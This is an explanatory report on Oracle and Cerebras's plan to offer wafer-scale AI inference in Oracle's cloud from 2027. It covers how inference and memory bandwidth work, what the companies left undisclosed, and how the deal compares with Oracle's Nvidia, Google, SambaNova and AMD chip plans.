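# Oracle's plan to offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027

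## The two companies and how AI inference works

On 27 October 2026, Oracle and Cerebras Systems announced that Oracle's cloud would offer AI services running on Cerebras computers. Cerebras builds these computers around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. The companies plan to open the service in 2027, and Oracle has not disclosed how much Cerebras hardware it will use, according to *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (Dina, 2026).

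The service is for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training comes earlier and produces the model from large amounts of data.

### Oracle and its cloud

A public cloud is a business that rents out computing over the internet. Its owner builds and equips data centers, then charges customers by the hour, by the amount of use or under a long contract. A company that wants an AI model to answer its customers' questions can pay for the answers without buying any chips. The industry calls the firms that run very large public clouds hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the biggest, and Oracle is a smaller one.

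Oracle became known for selling database software, which large organisations use to keep their records. For decades, most of its customers ran it on their own machines. As they moved to rented machines, Oracle had good reason to own some of those machines, and it built the business now called Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). Oracle entered this market well after Amazon, but AI probably made the late start matter less, since AI developers wanted huge blocks of new capacity that every cloud company had to build from scratch.

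Oracle's AI data centers are now among the largest in the world. AIwire's *Oracle Unveils Next-Gen Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Zettascale10 Cluster for AI* (2025), a reprint of an Oracle press release, describes a design that links hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs across several data centers. Most AI runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), and Nvidia makes most of these chips. Oracle used the design for a site in Abilene, Texas, which it built with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under a construction program named Stargate. Zeichick's *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* (2025), published on Oracle's own site, puts the size of such a cluster at 800,000 GPUs. The Cerebras machines will therefore join a cloud that already runs AI on GPUs at this scale, and they will need to do some part of that work better than GPUs do.

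### Cerebras and its wafer-sized chip

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon, and then cut the disk into separate chips. Cerebras instead cuts out the largest square that fits on the disk and uses it as a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE). The current version, the WSE-3, has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, according to the prospectus for the company's share sale (Cerebras, 2026). It measures about 21.5 centimetres on a side and has 58 times the area of Nvidia's B200 chip. It holds 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 small processing cores.

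Other companies cut their wafers up because every wafer has some flaws, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. A factory can throw out small chips that are defective, but a single flaw could ruin a chip that takes up the whole wafer. Cerebras therefore put spare blocks on the wafer, so that the chip can shut down a defective block and route data around it. The company also had to run wiring across the strips where the factory would normally cut. The finished processor goes into a computer called the CS-3, which supplies its power, cooling and network connections. An operator can link many CS-3s together.

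Cerebras was incorporated in April 2016. In a letter to investors in the prospectus, the founders date their first systems to 2020 and the second generation to 2022, and admit that the market was not ready for either. Early buyers were mostly in supercomputing and the life sciences. The company did not open its own cloud inference service until August 2024, so it has a little over two years of experience running the kind of service Oracle wants to offer.

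The next month, Cerebras (2024) announced that it had filed for a public offering, its first attempt at a stock market listing. In the filing's *Risk Factors* chapter, Cerebras disclosed that G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had supplied 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. G42 paid $65.4 million of the $78.7 million that Cerebras took in during 2023, according to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*.

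Cerebras withdrew its IPO filing in October 2025, days after closing a $1.1 billion private funding round at a valuation of $8.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). It went public in May 2026 at $185 a share. Cerebras (2026) reported selling 34.5 million shares for about $6.38 billion before fees. The shares later fell to about 46% below the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026), before a partnership with Nvidia lifted them on 1 December.

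Cerebras still depended heavily on Abu Dhabi customers by the time of its listing. G42's share of revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, supplied 62% in 2025. Cerebras discloses that accounting rules treat the two as related parties. Together they made up 86% of revenue, so Abu Dhabi's share had hardly changed. The contracts Cerebras signed with OpenAI and Amazon between December 2025 and March 2026 should change that mix. Oracle may change it further, but the size of the effect can't be estimated without a figure for the hardware.

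### What happens to one request

GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) uses the example of a user who gives a language model a long incident report and asks for three findings.

Software first splits the report and the question into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often part of a word, though common short words are usually one token each. The software then replaces each token with a number, and the model works on those numbers.

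The model itself is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the model means combining the numbers that represent the text with these weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. Developers often put the number of weights in a model's name. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has about 70 billion. If each weight takes two bytes, a common format, the weights alone fill about 140 gigabytes of memory.

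**Prefill** is the first stage, in which the machine processes the whole prompt. It has every token of the prompt from the start, so it can process many at the same time. In each layer, the model also computes and stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key is a kind of label that later tokens can match against, and the value is the information they get if they match. When the model processes a later token, it scores how well each stored key matches that token, then averages the values, giving the best matches the most weight. This step, called attention, lets the word "it" near the end of a report draw on the name of a machine at the beginning.

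The stored keys and values make up the **KV cache**. Without it, the model would have to process the entire report again for every new token of the answer. But the cache takes up more memory with each token the model reads or writes.

**Decode** is the second stage, in which the model generates the answer. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the machine can't generate all the tokens of a single answer in parallel, the way it processed the prompt. A 500-token answer takes about 500 runs through the model, one after another.

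The user therefore waits first for the answer to begin and then for it to finish. The first wait is mostly prefill and any time spent in a queue, while the second depends on the speed of decode. A machine can be fast at one stage and slow at the other. Prefill speed matters most when a user submits a long report and wants a short answer, and decode speed matters most when a short question calls for a long program.

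### Why memory sets the pace of decode

During prefill, a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it on many tokens of the prompt. During decode, it can use each fetched weight on only one new token of the answer. According to the *Business* chapter of Cerebras' 2024 filing, the full model must run for each word, which is true of models that use all their weights every time. Many recent models use only a portion of their weights for any given token, which reduces the data to fetch, but that portion is still large.

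Decode speed therefore depends mainly on how quickly the weights can reach the cores that do the arithmetic. The measure of this is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Memory capacity, by contrast, is how much data the memory can hold.

SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the chip itself, among the cores. It is very fast, but bulky and expensive per byte. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) sits beside the processor in the same package. It holds far more than SRAM and is faster than ordinary computer memory, but it is much slower than SRAM. A GPU has both. It keeps the model's weights in HBM, because they would not fit in its SRAM, and moves them to the cores as needed.

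The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which Cerebras puts at 250 times the on-chip memory of Nvidia's two-chip B200 package. Cerebras gives the memory's bandwidth as 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second, or 2,625 times the B200's. Its 2024 filing gave the same bandwidth for the WSE-3, but put it at 7,000 times that of Nvidia's H100, the leading GPU at the time. These ratios imply a bandwidth of about 3 terabytes a second for the H100 and about 8 for the B200. The WSE-3's lead over the B200 is still vast, but Oracle's service will compete with whatever Nvidia is selling in 2027.

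Cerebras also wrote in 2024 that GPUs can run at less than 5% of their capacity on interactive text generation, because their cores sit idle waiting for data. Cerebras competes with GPU makers, and its figure describes the case that suits it best. A GPU operator can process requests from many users together, so that each weight the chip fetches is used for all of them. This greatly increases the chip's total output, even if no user sees text appear any faster.

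Cerebras's design has its own drawback, which is limited memory capacity. The 140 gigabytes of weights in the example above are more than three times what one WSE-3 can hold, so keeping them all in SRAM takes at least four wafers, and the KV cache takes up additional memory. Whether the speed justifies using that much silicon depends on how much customers will pay for faster answers.

### Why agents made speed a selling point

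When a person is reading a model's answer on a screen, more speed adds little once the text appears faster than they can read it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, calling a model at each step and using the result to decide on the next. Nobody reads most of what an agent writes along the way, so reading speed no longer limits how much speed is useful.

The cloud company General Compute made this argument in September 2026 when it announced its own purchase from Cerebras. A coding agent calls the model to plan, then to write, test and revise, and each call has to wait for the one before it. Oracle and Cerebras likewise reasoned that every additional call to a model adds delay, according to the summary of their service in ServerNews' *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (2026).

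In an invented but realistic example, an agent makes 50 calls in a row and writes 400 tokens in each, or 20,000 in total. A programmer waiting for the result would wait 200 seconds at 100 tokens a second, and 20 seconds at 1,000. If the agent also spends two seconds after each call running the code it has just written, that adds 100 seconds in both cases, and the whole job goes from 300 seconds to 120. Generating text ten times faster therefore makes the task two and a half times faster. The benefit will be greatest for agents that mostly write or reason, and smallest for those that spend their time waiting on other software.

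Agents also make the prompt longer. Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, pointed out in the announcement of the company's partnership with Nvidia (NVIDIA, 2026) that agents carry more context from one step to the next. That context has to go through prefill or sit in the KV cache, and fast decode doesn't shorten prefill. Nvidia and Cerebras's joint design runs prefill on Nvidia's GPUs and decode on the Cerebras machines.

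Everyone quoted here on the value of speed sells fast inference. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how many customers will pay extra to save time, or how much they will pay.

### Judging a service that has not opened

Nobody can yet time a request on the Oracle service or compare its price with that of a GPU, so any judgment of it has to rely on indirect evidence. The companies' statements establish what they have promised, and Oracle's purchases from other chipmakers give a sense of how large a commitment this might be. Engineering analysis can explain why a wafer-sized chip should be quick at decode. Speed tests can check whether it is, but they ran on machines operated by Cerebras or someone else, with models that Oracle may or may not offer. Other customers' experience helps in judging whether Cerebras can deliver in quantity and on time. Its accounts help in judging whether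 it can afford to, and its share price gives an indication of what investors expect. Passing any one of these checks wouldn't be enough, because even a very fast chip could arrive late or cost too much for most of the work that customers have.

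## What the two companies said and what they left out

Oracle and Cerebras announced Cerebras Inference on OCI at AI World, Oracle's annual conference. *Cerebras to bring fast AI inference to Oracle cloud* (Sugue, 2026) reports that they described it as "planned to be available in calendar year 2027". The word "calendar" matters because Oracle's financial year ends in May and its fiscal 2027 is already under way, so "2027" alone could have meant a launch within months. The stated plan allows Oracle to open the service at any time from January to December 2027.

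The companies want to sell the service to AI labs, enterprises and developers, who will probably need different things. An AI lab has trained its own model and needs machines to run it on. A large business more often wants to use someone else's model, with guarantees about privacy and uptime. An independent developer may want to send a few thousand requests and pay only for those. Oracle and Cerebras have not said whether one product will suit all three, or which they will serve first.

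The companies also gave no figure for speed, which is the main reason to buy the service. Cerebras is usually willing to give such figures. In the March 2026 press release announcing Amazon's Cerebras service, Cerebras described its processor as more than 20 times faster than the competition. Any figure for Oracle's service would depend on the model, and the companies have not named any models.

### Dedicated AI Clusters

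Oracle will offer the new service alongside its existing AI infrastructure, including the Dedicated AI Clusters in OCI Enterprise AI, its service for businesses that want to run AI models and build agents. A Dedicated AI Cluster is a group of machines that Oracle maintains and reserves for one customer. The customer chooses a model that Oracle supports, decides how much capacity to reserve, and creates the cluster. It then sets up an endpoint, an address where its software can send prompts and get answers. Customers can also use a cluster to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data.

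A customer with a dedicated cluster pays for the time it reserves, even when the machines are idle. Customers who share machines instead pay for the amount of text processed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reserved machine costs $100 an hour and can generate 10 million tokens an hour. A customer who uses all of that capacity pays $10 per million tokens, while one who uses a tenth of it pays $100 per million tokens. Reserved machines therefore suit customers with heavy, steady traffic.

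This could be a bigger obstacle with Cerebras machines than with GPUs. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs at least four wafers at two bytes per weight, but one Nvidia B200 can hold the same weights in its HBM. If Oracle reserved whole Cerebras machines for each customer, the smallest order for that model would be four CS-3s. Storing the weights in a more compact format would reduce the number, though probably not to one. An AI lab might be happy to reserve that much, but most developers would need a shared service.

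It is not clear whether customers will be able to order Cerebras machines as Dedicated AI Clusters. Sugue describes the new service as offered alongside the clusters, which suggests a separate product. ServerNews's summary of the release says the partnership involves Oracle's existing infrastructure, including the clusters, which could mean Cerebras hardware will become another option when a customer creates a cluster.

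### What each executive emphasised

Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, said an agent needs inference for every step it takes, so faster inference lets it do more "without making users wait". General Compute made the same argument for its own purchase.

Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, said that "AI inference demands choice" and called the Cerebras service "another ultrafast and deterministic option" in a broad range. His emphasis differs from Feldman's, as one would expect from their businesses. Feldman has one kind of machine to sell and needs customers to care about what it does best, while Thiagarajan rents out many kinds and can do well whichever one the customer picks. Oracle also announced deals with several other chipmakers that day, so his statement doesn't show that Oracle favors Cerebras in particular.

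Thiagarajan didn't explain what he meant by "deterministic". Engineers sometimes use the word for a system that always gives the same output for the same input. In chip design it more often means that an operation takes a known, fixed amount of time, and since he paired it with "ultrafast", he probably meant predictable timing. That would be useful for agents that make many calls in a row. If one call in a hundred is unusually slow and the delays are independent, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one slow call (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395), compared with 1% for a person who makes a single request.

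Even if a chip's timing is predictable, the service's response time may not be, because requests also have to cross a network and may wait in a queue when many customers are active. Oracle could promise a maximum response time in its contracts, which would be much more useful to a customer than a description of the timing as predictable.

Thiagarajan said nothing about cost in his Cerebras statement. In a more general statement about Oracle's range of chips, he told customers they could choose on "performance, throughput and economics" (Nellis, 2026, *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*, Reuters). Neither executive has claimed that the Cerebras service will be cheap, though one omitted word is weak evidence about its price.

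### How much hardware

Feldman came closest to describing the deal's size in an interview with Nellis. He called it a "massive expansion" of Cerebras's base of top-tier customers, then said, "We're being deployed in other people's data centers at large scale."

Neither remark gives the size of Oracle's order. The first refers to data centers in the plural and in the present tense, but the Oracle service won't open until 2027, so Feldman was probably including Amazon and perhaps others. The second describes the kind of customer Cerebras can now attract, and Oracle would count as top-tier even if it started with a few racks.

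Oracle and its suppliers sometimes publish quantities. In October 2025, AMD (2025) announced that Oracle would begin with 50,000 of its MI450 GPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The lack of a comparable figure for Cerebras is some evidence that the first order is small or that the companies haven't settled its size. This evidence isn't strong, because Oracle was also vague about a much larger deal on the day of the Cerebras announcement. It described its new Nvidia purchase only as "multi-gigawatt scale" and gave no value.

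Cerebras might also reasonably prefer not to give a count of wafers because it could look misleadingly small beside a count of GPUs. A WSE-3 has about 29 times the combined area of the two chips in a B200 package, so a thousand wafers would contain about as much silicon as 29,000 B200s.

A large order could exist without a separate securities filing. US rules require listed companies to report major contracts promptly, but they exempt many contracts made in the ordinary course of business, and selling computers is Cerebras's ordinary business.

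### The other missing terms

The table below sets out what the companies had made public, going by the accounts of Sugue, ServerNews, Dina and Nellis.

| Term | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Nothing from Oracle; "at large scale" from Feldman, about several data centers |
| Contract value | Nothing |
| Ownership and financing | Feldman counts Oracle as a customer; Oracle has not explained how it will finance the chips |
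| Machine generation | A Wafer-Scale Engine, with no model number |
| Location | Oracle's data centers, with no regions named |
| AI models | None named |
| Price | Nothing |
| Speed | "Ultrafast", with no figure |
| Launch date | Calendar year 2027, with no month or quarter |

Ownership is probably the most important of these for Cerebras, after quantity. If Oracle buys the machines, Cerebras gets paid even if few customers use them, and Oracle bears the loss. If Cerebras keeps ownership and takes a share of the fees, it has to pay for the machines before customers use them. Feldman's description of Oracle as a customer suggests a purchase or a lease, and Nellis refers to "chip purchases" when discussing the day's deals as a group. But Nellis also reports that Oracle told investors in September that its customers were increasingly paying for the chips themselves, so an AI lab that wanted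 Cerebras machines in an Oracle data center might have to pay for them.

Which generation of machine Oracle uses will affect both speed and price. Amazon was more specific in March, when it named the CS-3 as the machine and Bedrock, its service for using AI models, as the way customers would reach it, and promised a launch in the coming months. Oracle's launch is further off, and Cerebras has already introduced a successor, the CS-4, which ServerNews describes as a rack with three faster-running versions of the WSE-3. Oracle could launch with either machine or a later one, so speed tests on a CS-3 will give only a rough idea of what its customers will get.

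Whether a customer can use the service may depend on which models it offers. Engineers have to adapt a model to run on Cerebras hardware, so a model that Oracle already offers on GPUs won't automatically be available there. A business that has built its software around an unavailable model would have to switch models or go without the service. An AI lab would need to know whether it can bring its own model and who would adapt it.

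Location matters most to customers who must keep their data in a particular country. Oracle has data centers in many countries, but a customer in Germany may gain little if the Cerebras machines are all in Texas. For all customers, distance adds a delay to every call, and the delay becomes more noticeable as the machine gets faster. In a job of 50 consecutive calls, an extra tenth of a second per call adds five seconds. In the earlier example, that job took 20 seconds of text generation at 1,000 tokens a second, so the delay would add a quarter to that time. ServerNews reports that Cerebras intends to install 200 megawatts of AI capacity in Europe by the end of 2026, but does not connect those plans with Oracle.

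### Clay Magouyrk's earlier remark

Oracle had mentioned Cerebras in public before, on an earnings call apparently held in March 2026. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that Oracle continually offers the latest accelerators (chips designed to speed up AI work). He listed Nvidia and AMD first, then newer designs from companies such as Cerebras and Positron, another chip startup.

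Taken literally, this would mean that Oracle already offered Cerebras chips about seven months before it announced that it would. That is hard to believe, at least for a service open to all customers, because in October Thiagarajan said that the deal "will add" an option to Oracle's range, and Feldman presented Oracle as a new customer. Oracle also can't have bought much by the end of 2025, because Cerebras's accounts show that its two Abu Dhabi customers supplied 86% of its revenue that year.

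Magouyrk may have meant a trial or a private installation for a single customer. More likely, he was describing Oracle's general policy of buying from many chipmakers and citing Cerebras as an example of where it was heading. Any of these would fit with a public launch in 2027.

The remark suggests that Oracle was interested in Cerebras by early 2026, which makes the October plan look a little more serious. But an executive's mention of a chipmaker is a poor guide to what customers will be able to order. In the same remark, Magouyrk named Positron, which Nellis does not list among the suppliers in his report on Oracle's October announcements.

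### Whether "planned" binds anyone

Sugue writes that the two companies "have agreed" to bring Cerebras inference to Oracle's cloud, so some kind of agreement exists. It might oblige Oracle to take a minimum number of machines and Cerebras to deliver them by a certain date, or it might equally be a loose agreement to develop a service together and negotiate orders later. The word "planned" is compatible with both. Some of the coverage omitted that word. ServerNews wrote that the service will become available in 2027, and Dina wrote that Oracle will offer it.

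The announcement itself gives customers little to rely on. A company that delayed buying GPU capacity to wait for the Oracle service would probably have no legal claim if the service opened in 2028 or never opened.

American companies usually attach a warning to their press releases that their "forward-looking statements" may turn out to be wrong. In the Amazon release, the warning covered both the expected benefits of Cerebras's products and the transaction itself. Cerebras included a similar warning in a July 2026 release, after its stock market listing. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, such warnings protect listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong. The law protects companies much less when they misstate a present fact.

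The joint press release is decent evidence of what both companies intended when they issued it. Oracle let Cerebras use its name, and the head of Oracle's cloud business publicly endorsed the plan, which he would have been unlikely to do if it were still under discussion. The release is weaker evidence for the launch date, since Oracle can postpone with little consequence beyond embarrassment. It is almost no evidence of the machine's performance, because both companies profit if customers believe the machine performs well, and neither offered a measurement.

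As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have disclosed any of the missing terms. The most relevant later news is the partnership NVIDIA and Cerebras announced on 1 December. Oracle will have both companies' machines in its data centers and could adopt the joint design. It might then need fewer Cerebras machines to serve the same number of users, because GPUs would take over prefill.

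Cerebras tells investors to watch its regulatory filings, its investor relations page, and its X and LinkedIn accounts for important news. Customers may learn more from Oracle's documentation. Before Oracle can take orders, it will have to publish the models, regions and prices, or at least share these details with the customers it invites first.

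## Oracle's other chip suppliers and its spending

Oracle announced the Cerebras service alongside several other chip deals, which suggest that Cerebras will be a specialist option in a cloud that still runs mostly on Nvidia's chips.

The table compares the chips that Oracle offers or plans to offer. Most of the plans date from October 2026, but the AMD plan is a year older.

| Chip | Purpose | Stated size | Status |
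|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Training and inference | "Multi-gigawatt scale" | On sale since October 2026, with expansion planned |
| Nvidia Vera CPU | General computing, including agents' work between model calls | Hundreds of thousands | On sale since October 2026 |
| Google TPU | Training and inference | Undisclosed | From 2027, growing over several years |
| SambaNova SN50 | Inference, especially decode | No figure reported | Planned |
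| Intel Xeon 6 | Host processor in some Nvidia servers | Two per server, no total reported | Planned |
| AMD MI450 | Training and inference | 50,000 GPUs at first | Planned start in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Inference | No figure reported | Reported by CNBC |
| Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine | Inference | Undisclosed | Planned for calendar year 2027 |

### Nvidia still comes first

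Oracle was already offering Nvidia's newest machines in its cloud on the day of the Cerebras announcement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). OpenAI had trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on an Oracle cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's previous generation. Neither Oracle nor Cerebras has named a customer for the Cerebras service.

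Gigawatts measure the electricity that the machines draw. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that Vera Rubin systems can bring Nvidia up to $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt, Nellis reports. Two gigawatts could therefore cost up to $80 billion. Some of this may not be a new order, because Oracle (2025) had already promised "multi-gigawatt" capacity when it announced its Zettascale10 clusters a year earlier, and the two plans may overlap.

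Nvidia's launch also gives a rough idea of how long Oracle needs to prepare a new machine. In June 2026 Oracle was among the first companies to receive a Vera Rubin rack for testing, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 stigao u Oracle i CoreWeave* (2026). Thiagarajan posted photographs of it, and the system was on sale about four months later. A Cerebras machine might take longer because Oracle has less experience with the design. A photograph of a Cerebras machine in an Oracle data center would be better evidence about the launch date than a new press release.

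Oracle also plans to install hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, according to *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure to Deploy Hundreds of Thousands of Nvidia Vera CPUs*. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software. AI agents need CPUs between calls to a model, for example to test code, use other programs or retrieve data, as ServerNews' *NVIDIA и Oracle расширят инфраструктуру OCI на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) explains.

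The agent in the earlier example makes 50 calls and runs code for two seconds after each. With text generation at 1,000 tokens a second, the job took 120 seconds, including 100 spent running code. Doubling the generation speed again would save 10 seconds, while running the code twice as fast would save 50. Once generation is fast, some agents may therefore benefit more from better CPUs than from an even faster inference chip.

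Oracle does not appear to be turning away from Nvidia. When Oracle launched Zettascale10, Thiagarajan said its partnership with Nvidia was among those that had defined the AI market, according to Nvidia. Executives routinely praise their partners, so Oracle's purchases are stronger evidence.

### Competitors in Oracle's own range

SambaNova may be Cerebras's most direct competitor at Oracle. The Intel-backed startup makes a chip called a Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit, which spreads the steps of a calculation across its surface and passes results from one step to the next, reducing trips to memory. According to *SambaNova scales dataflow for AI inference* (Peddie, 2026), the fifth-generation chip, the SN50, is for the decode-heavy work that agents and long prompts create. Cerebras makes much the same case for its own machines.

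Oracle plans to install racks of SN50s from the startup SambaNova for AI labs, according to *SambaNova and Oracle Collaborate to Bring High-Performance Inference to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* (2026). Oracle and Cerebras also want to reach AI labs. SambaNova has another prominent customer in JPMorganChase, which chose it as an inference supplier in July 2026, according to Blake's *SambaNova Systems Lands Emergys Deal for Agentic AI* (2026). If Cerebras delivered late or charged too much, Oracle could turn to SambaNova for some of the same work.

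Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it designed for AI and has long used in its own data centers, are a broader threat. The eighth generation includes one version for training, the TPU 8t, and one for inference, the TPU 8i, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文将于2027年在云平台提供谷歌TPU*. Oracle will start installing TPUs in 2027 and add more over time. It is the first rival hyperscaler to get them, according to Deutscher's *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (2026).

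Google and Oracle have not disclosed the capacity, the prices or which TPUs Oracle will offer, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The capacity, prices and models for Oracle's Cerebras offering have not been disclosed either.

Oracle may also deploy Jalapeño, OpenAI's own inference chip. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that Oracle intends to do so. The report is plausible because OpenAI already runs its models in Oracle's data centers, but an announcement from either company would be stronger evidence. OpenAI said in August that Jalapeño could run some open-source models 1.5 times as fast as competing chips. OpenAI is also a Cerebras customer, so Jalapeño could take over some work that would otherwise need Cerebras machines. OpenAI could equally be so short of capacity that it wants both.

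AMD's position is less clear. Oracle has already offered AMD's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's, starting with the MI300X in 2024 and adding the newer MI355X in October 2025. It was due to start making the 50,000 MI450s available to customers in the third quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 September. Nellis's account of the October 2026 announcements does not mention AMD, so it neither confirms that the rollout started nor suggests a delay. The 50,000 figure is best treated as a plan from 2025, which customers can test by checking whether Oracle will rent them an MI450.

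In AMD's release, Oracle also included a disclaimer that the information describes its general product direction and "is not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality." The disclaimer advises customers not to rely on the information when they decide what to buy. Unlike the AMD plan, the Cerebras plan specifies neither a quantity nor a quarter, so customers have at least as much reason to be cautious about it.

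GPUs are also improving quickly. AMD's MI450 has up to 432 gigabytes of HBM and 20 terabytes a second of bandwidth. One chip could hold three copies of the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example. The WSE-3's stated bandwidth is about 1,050 times that of the MI450, less than half its lead over Nvidia's B200.

ServerNews reports that Oracle plans to offer servers that combine eight Rubin GPUs with two 64-core Intel Xeon 6 processors. These servers suit customers whose software needs x86, the processor family that most business servers use. The Xeons will manage the GPUs and run ordinary software, so they don't compete with Cerebras.

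### Why a cloud company stocks several kinds of chip

Oracle's official reason is that different AI tasks need different hardware. The quotation in the headline of Hale (2026), *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*, makes the same point. The argument is reasonable because training a model, reading a long report and quickly writing a program put different demands on a chip, and the best machine for one may be wasteful for another.

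Shortages are another reason to use several suppliers. Computing time is reportedly starting to run out at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Oracle is fitting its data centers with every accelerator on the market so that businesses don't have to wait, according to LeMagIT's *Oracle AI World 2026* (2026). A cloud company with several suppliers can still grow if one delivers late.

Using several chip suppliers only partly protects Oracle from delays. Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras all rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips, so a problem there could hold up all three. Cerebras is less exposed to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, because its WSE-3 chip keeps a model's weights in SRAM on the wafer. Any supplier's chips would still sit unused if a data center wasn't finished or had no electricity. ServerNews has reported delays at Oracle's Project Jupiter site in New Mexico and trouble connecting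 a large site in Wisconsin to the grid.

Oracle also gains bargaining power with Nvidia. A buyer that depends on Nvidia has little room to negotiate price or delivery dates. If some of Oracle's customers can use TPUs or Cerebras machines instead, Oracle can threaten to move part of its spending. The alternative has to be real, but Oracle could benefit from offering Cerebras machines even if few customers ever chose them.

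A very large customer can effectively decide what hardware a cloud company buys. ServerNews reports that Oracle leased 100,000 advanced accelerators to the Chinese company Tencent. For a contract of that size, it makes sense to install whatever the customer wants. Oracle could likewise install more Cerebras hardware for an AI lab that had adapted its models to it and wanted more.

These motives would lead to orders of very different sizes. A few racks might be enough to improve Oracle's bargaining position or let customers experiment. Relieving a shortage would take many machines, and a request from a major AI lab could mean a large order for that one customer, with little left for anyone else. Oracle hasn't said which motive mattered most for Cerebras, so its decision to offer the machines is weak evidence that it expects broad demand for them.

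### What the variety costs

Each kind of chip needs its own software. Programs for Nvidia GPUs commonly use Nvidia's CUDA tools, while AMD has a separate set called ROCm, and Google and Cerebras have their own. Engineers have to adapt a model to each set of tools, check that its answers are still correct, and repeat some of this work when the model or the software changes. Unless Cerebras does this work itself, Oracle has to spread the expense over far fewer customers for a few Cerebras racks than for a widely used GPU.

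Small fleets also need proportionally more spares. If 2% of machines are out of order at any time, and they fail independently, a fleet of 1,000 will have an average of 20 down, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Keeping 29 spares (two standard deviations above the average) would nearly always be enough. If Oracle instead had ten incompatible fleets of 100 machines, each would have an average of two down, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and would need about five spares, or 50 in all.

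A big pool of identical machines can also absorb a surge from one customer while others are quiet, but each small pool needs its own spare capacity. Technicians have to learn how to power, cool and repair every design, and a wafer-sized processor has little in common with a standard server.

Idle machines could be the largest cost. When demand for inference falls, Oracle can rent out its GPUs for training, scientific computing or graphics. Cerebras machines can also do some other work, but Oracle has announced only an inference service for them. If customers don't pay for the extra speed, Oracle may have fewer ways to recover what it spent on them than it would with GPUs.

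Oracle can reduce some of these costs by connecting different chips to one network. Oracle (2026) calls its suite of networking products Acceleron. It includes a custom SmartNIC, a card that manages network traffic and security so that the server's main processor doesn't have to.

In the TPU deal, for example, the TPUs within a cluster will communicate over Google's own copper and optical links. The optical system uses tiny mirrors to aim light at the right servers, which saves the electricity needed to convert repeatedly between light and electrical signals. Acceleron links the cluster to Oracle's databases and storage, Deutscher explains. Oracle therefore doesn't have to redesign Google's internal network to make the chips useful to its customers. Cerebras machines could probably connect in a similar way, and a fast shared network would also help if Oracle adopted the joint Nvidia and Cerebras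 design.

Accounts differ on how much of Nvidia's networking equipment Acceleron replaces. Nellis reports that Oracle's Nvidia systems will use Oracle's networking chips in place of some of Nvidia's. ServerNews, however, lists Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches and BlueField-4 network processors as parts of Acceleron. Both can be true if Oracle replaces only some components. Either way, Oracle is trying to rely less on Nvidia for parts of the system while buying far more of Nvidia's GPUs.

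Thiagarajan described the Cerebras service as "deterministic", a word Oracle also uses for its Nvidia clusters. In a blog post about those clusters, Oracle promises "deterministic performance" from Acceleron and, in the same passage, describes the network as predictable. This supports the reading that Thiagarajan meant predictable timing. It also means the description doesn't set Cerebras apart as much as it might seem to.

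### How Oracle pays

In September 2026, Oracle kept its capital spending target for fiscal 2027, which ends in May, at about $90 billion to $95 billion, according to Nellis. Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers.

At Huang's highest figure, two gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems would take 84% to 89% of the year's spending target, before Oracle paid for any buildings or other chips. Oracle will therefore probably have to spread the expansion over several years, get customers to pay for part of it, or both.

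An order that is large for Cerebras could still be a small share of Oracle's capital spending target for fiscal 2027. A $1 billion order, for illustration, would be about 1% of the target. The order might also fall outside fiscal 2027, because the service could open as late as December 2027 and Oracle could buy the machines after its next financial year begins in June. So the target doesn't put a useful limit on the size of the Cerebras deal.

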